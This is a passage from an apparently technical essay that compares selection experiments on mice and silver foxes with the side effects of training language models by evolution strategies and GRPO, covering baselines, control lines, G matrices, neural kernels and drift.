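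Whitehead and colleagues applied the test to 100 breeding pairs from generation 97, which they housed together for life. The selected pairs weaned an average of 9.07 pups from their first litters, compared with 7.62 for the control pairs, but the lines varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.15). The two groups also did not differ significantly in lifespan or in the number of pups they weaned over their lives. Lifetime pup numbers did differ significantly among the four selected lines and among the four control lines, and Whitehead and colleagues attribute such differences partly to drift. With so few lines, the experiment could have missed a modest correlated response.

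The control lines also reveal changes that selection did not cause. At generation 22, both groups weaned about 10.4 pups per litter. By generation 97, the average had fallen by 1.3 pups in the selected lines and by 2.8 in the control lines. Without the controls, a researcher might have blamed the decline in the selected lines on breeding for running. Whitehead and colleagues suspect that inbreeding reduced litter sizes in both groups, and a different diet may have contributed.

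In a comparison of optimizers, each training run corresponds to a line. With Hoy and colleagues' three runs per optimizer, a test like the one Whitehead and colleagues used would have four degrees of freedom. The runs with random rewards proposed in the section on unlearning could serve as the control lines.

### The tame foxes and the choice of baseline

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, and describes these as by-products of the selection. It also reports that selecting wild-caught rats for tameness changed traits that nobody had selected for.

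The dispute is about what Belyaev's foxes were like before the experiment. *The taming of the neural crest* pointed out in 2016 that they came from farms, not the wild. According to *Fear and Foxes*, some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers kept foxes that had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity. *Being a Dog* says that the farmed population had already been selected for docility for more than 50 generations. Some of the changes that people attribute to the experiment may therefore predate it.

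Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, tested this idea on 73 skulls. They cite Lord and colleagues' objection that earlier work had treated the experiment's unselected foxes as if they were wild, although their ancestors had lived on farms for over 60 years. Kistner and colleagues recorded 29 points on each skull, adjusted for size and position, and calculated the distance between the average shapes of three groups:

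| Groups compared | Difference in skull shape |
|---|---|
| Tame and unselected farmed foxes | 0.0145 |
| Tame and wild foxes | 0.0391 |
| Unselected farmed and wild foxes | 0.0351 |

Selection for tameness appears to have changed the skull 2.7 times as much when the selected foxes are compared with wild foxes as when they are compared with unselected farmed foxes. Relative to skull size, the space for the brain was also about 7% larger in wild foxes than in either farmed group, so Belyaev's selection alone can't explain the difference.

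The unselected foxes are the better baseline for measuring the experiment's effect, and the wild foxes are better for measuring the combined effect of farming and selection. Most of the wild foxes died between 1894 and 1900, so changes over time or the effects of living in captivity could account for some of the gap between them and the farmed foxes. The study also had only one tame and one unselected population, which makes drift hard to rule out, although the breeders brought in foxes from other farms to limit it. Whether selection for tameness caused the floppy ears and curly tails can't be determined from skulls.

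The same choice of baseline arises for language models. Hoy and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. If they had used the model before that training as their baseline, they would have attributed the effects of the instruction training to ES and GRPO.

### Why the two kinds of ratio can't be compared directly

It is hard to tell whether selection or gradient descent is more precise by comparing a ratio for the mice with one for a language model, because the two cases differ in several ways.

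Lande's equation describes the average of a population, whereas a developer usually trains and releases a single model. G measures existing heritable differences between individuals. A single model has no such differences, and its kernel measures how its answers would shift if its weights changed. A population's average can also stay the same while some of its members become more extreme, which has no equivalent in a single model.

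G itself changes. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* explains that mutation and drift alter it unpredictably over tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection. *Experimental evolution of a pheromone signal* found that the genetic covariances between the components of a moth's scent changed after selection on the scent. The kernel can also change during training, although *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable when language models are fine-tuned. A ratio calculated from the initial G or kernel may therefore be wrong after many generations or training steps.

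Units are an even greater problem when comparing changes between fields than within biology. Biologists can put changes in running distance and heart size on a common scale by dividing each by the trait's standard deviation in the population. A single model has no population, so researchers would first have to create one, for example by training the model several times or adding noise to its weights, and the standard deviation would depend on how they created it.

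There is also no agreed probe set. Studies of the wheel-running mice have covered body size, hearts, nest building, anxiety and care of the young, partly because the researchers had reason to expect changes in those traits. Another laboratory could choose different traits and get a different ratio. Unmeasured traits also matter for prediction. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits in natural populations often fail to evolve as predicted, or evolve in the opposite direction, because they are correlated with traits that nobody measured.

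### How far evolution strategies resemble selection

ES is the closest of the optimizers in this comparison to natural selection, because it tests a population of varied copies and favours the better ones. The resemblance is mathematical as well. Each copy's weights differ from the original model's by random noise of size σ. For small noise, the covariance between the copies' outputs on two inputs is

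σ² · k(x′, x)

The kernel, multiplied by σ², is therefore the G matrix of the ES population. Hoy and colleagues show that the useful part of an ES update acts like a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of ασ/σ_R, where α is the step size and σ_R is the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. If ES and plain gradient descent start from the same model and pursue the same reward, their small steps should have the same side-effect ratio on average. Any difference must come from drift, from steps too large for the approximation or, with AdamW, from the rescaling of individual weights.

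Drift also has a similar form. Hoy and colleagues set α to half of σ, so drift in outputs that don't affect the reward has a covariance of G/(4N) per round, or G/120 with 30 copies. In the mice, the covariance is about G/35 per generation.

The main difference is what happens to the variation. Frank explains that strong selection uses up heritable variation in the selected direction, which slows further progress until mutation or another process restores that variation. The wheel-running mice stopped improving after roughly 17 to 27 generations. ES discards its copies after every round and creates new ones with the same amount of noise, so it never runs out of variation. CMA-ES, another evolution strategy, adjusts the shape of its noise as it learns, but Frank notes that it also maintains enough variation to keep searching.

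ES also has no lineages, because it discards the copies. Whatever an individual copy gains survives only through its contribution to the average. In a natural population, by contrast, a new variant can survive for many generations, spread, and combine with other variants when animals mate.

This averaging limits side effects. If a developer instead replaced the original model with the best of the 30 copies, the new model would have all of that copy's random changes, including those that had nothing to do with its high reward. Its squared distance from the original would be σ²d, where d is the number of weights, compared with about σ²d/120 for an ES update with Hoy and colleagues' settings. Selection among whole models could therefore cause much more drift per round than ES does.

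Experiments with ES are thus better evidence about selection that makes small changes to a population's average than about selection that keeps whole individuals. To study selection of the second kind, researchers could keep several separate populations of models, copy the best members of each with small random changes, and let their descendants persist. As in the mouse experiment, they would need control populations in which they chose the survivors at random.
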